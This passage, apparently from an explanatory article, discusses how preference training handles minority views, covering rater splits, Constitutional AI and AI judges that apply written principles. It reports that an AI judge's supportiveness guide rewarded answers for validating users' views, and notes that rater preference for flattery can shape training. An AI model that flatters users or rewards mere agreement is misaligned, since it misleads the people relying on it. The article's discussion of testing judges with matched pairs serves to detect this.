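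A third possibility is to train the model to reproduce the raters' split, so that 30% of its answers give the minority view. This protects that view directly, but on a factual question it would give many users the wrong answer. It may also be unnecessary, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models are better at stating how opinion divides than at imitating it. On a question of value, a model could therefore describe the split and give each side's reasons in a single answer. That answer would be longer, and the same approach would create false balance where the evidence is one-sided.

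### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also replace some of the raters' judgments with written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. An AI judge then uses the principles to pick the better answer in each pair, and its choices train the reward model. In the original version, AI judgments replaced human ones only for harmlessness. People still judged helpfulness, where a preference for flattery is most likely to affect training.

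A principle can protect minority views regardless of how many people hold them, which a vote can't. For example, it might tell the model to describe each main position on a disputed question of value in terms its supporters would accept. People can also read the principle and argue about it. But whoever writes the principles decides which questions count as disputed, so a minority view they consider plainly wrong gets no protection.

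The AI judge must then interpret the rule, and it learned much of its judgment from human text and ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed in 2026 how this can go wrong, when an AI-written guide to supportiveness rewarded answers for validating users' views. A principle of valuing honest disagreement might instead reward contradiction for its own sake. Developers can test for both errors by giving the judge matched pairs of conversations, with the user right in one and wrong in the other, and checking that it prefers agreement only when the user is right.
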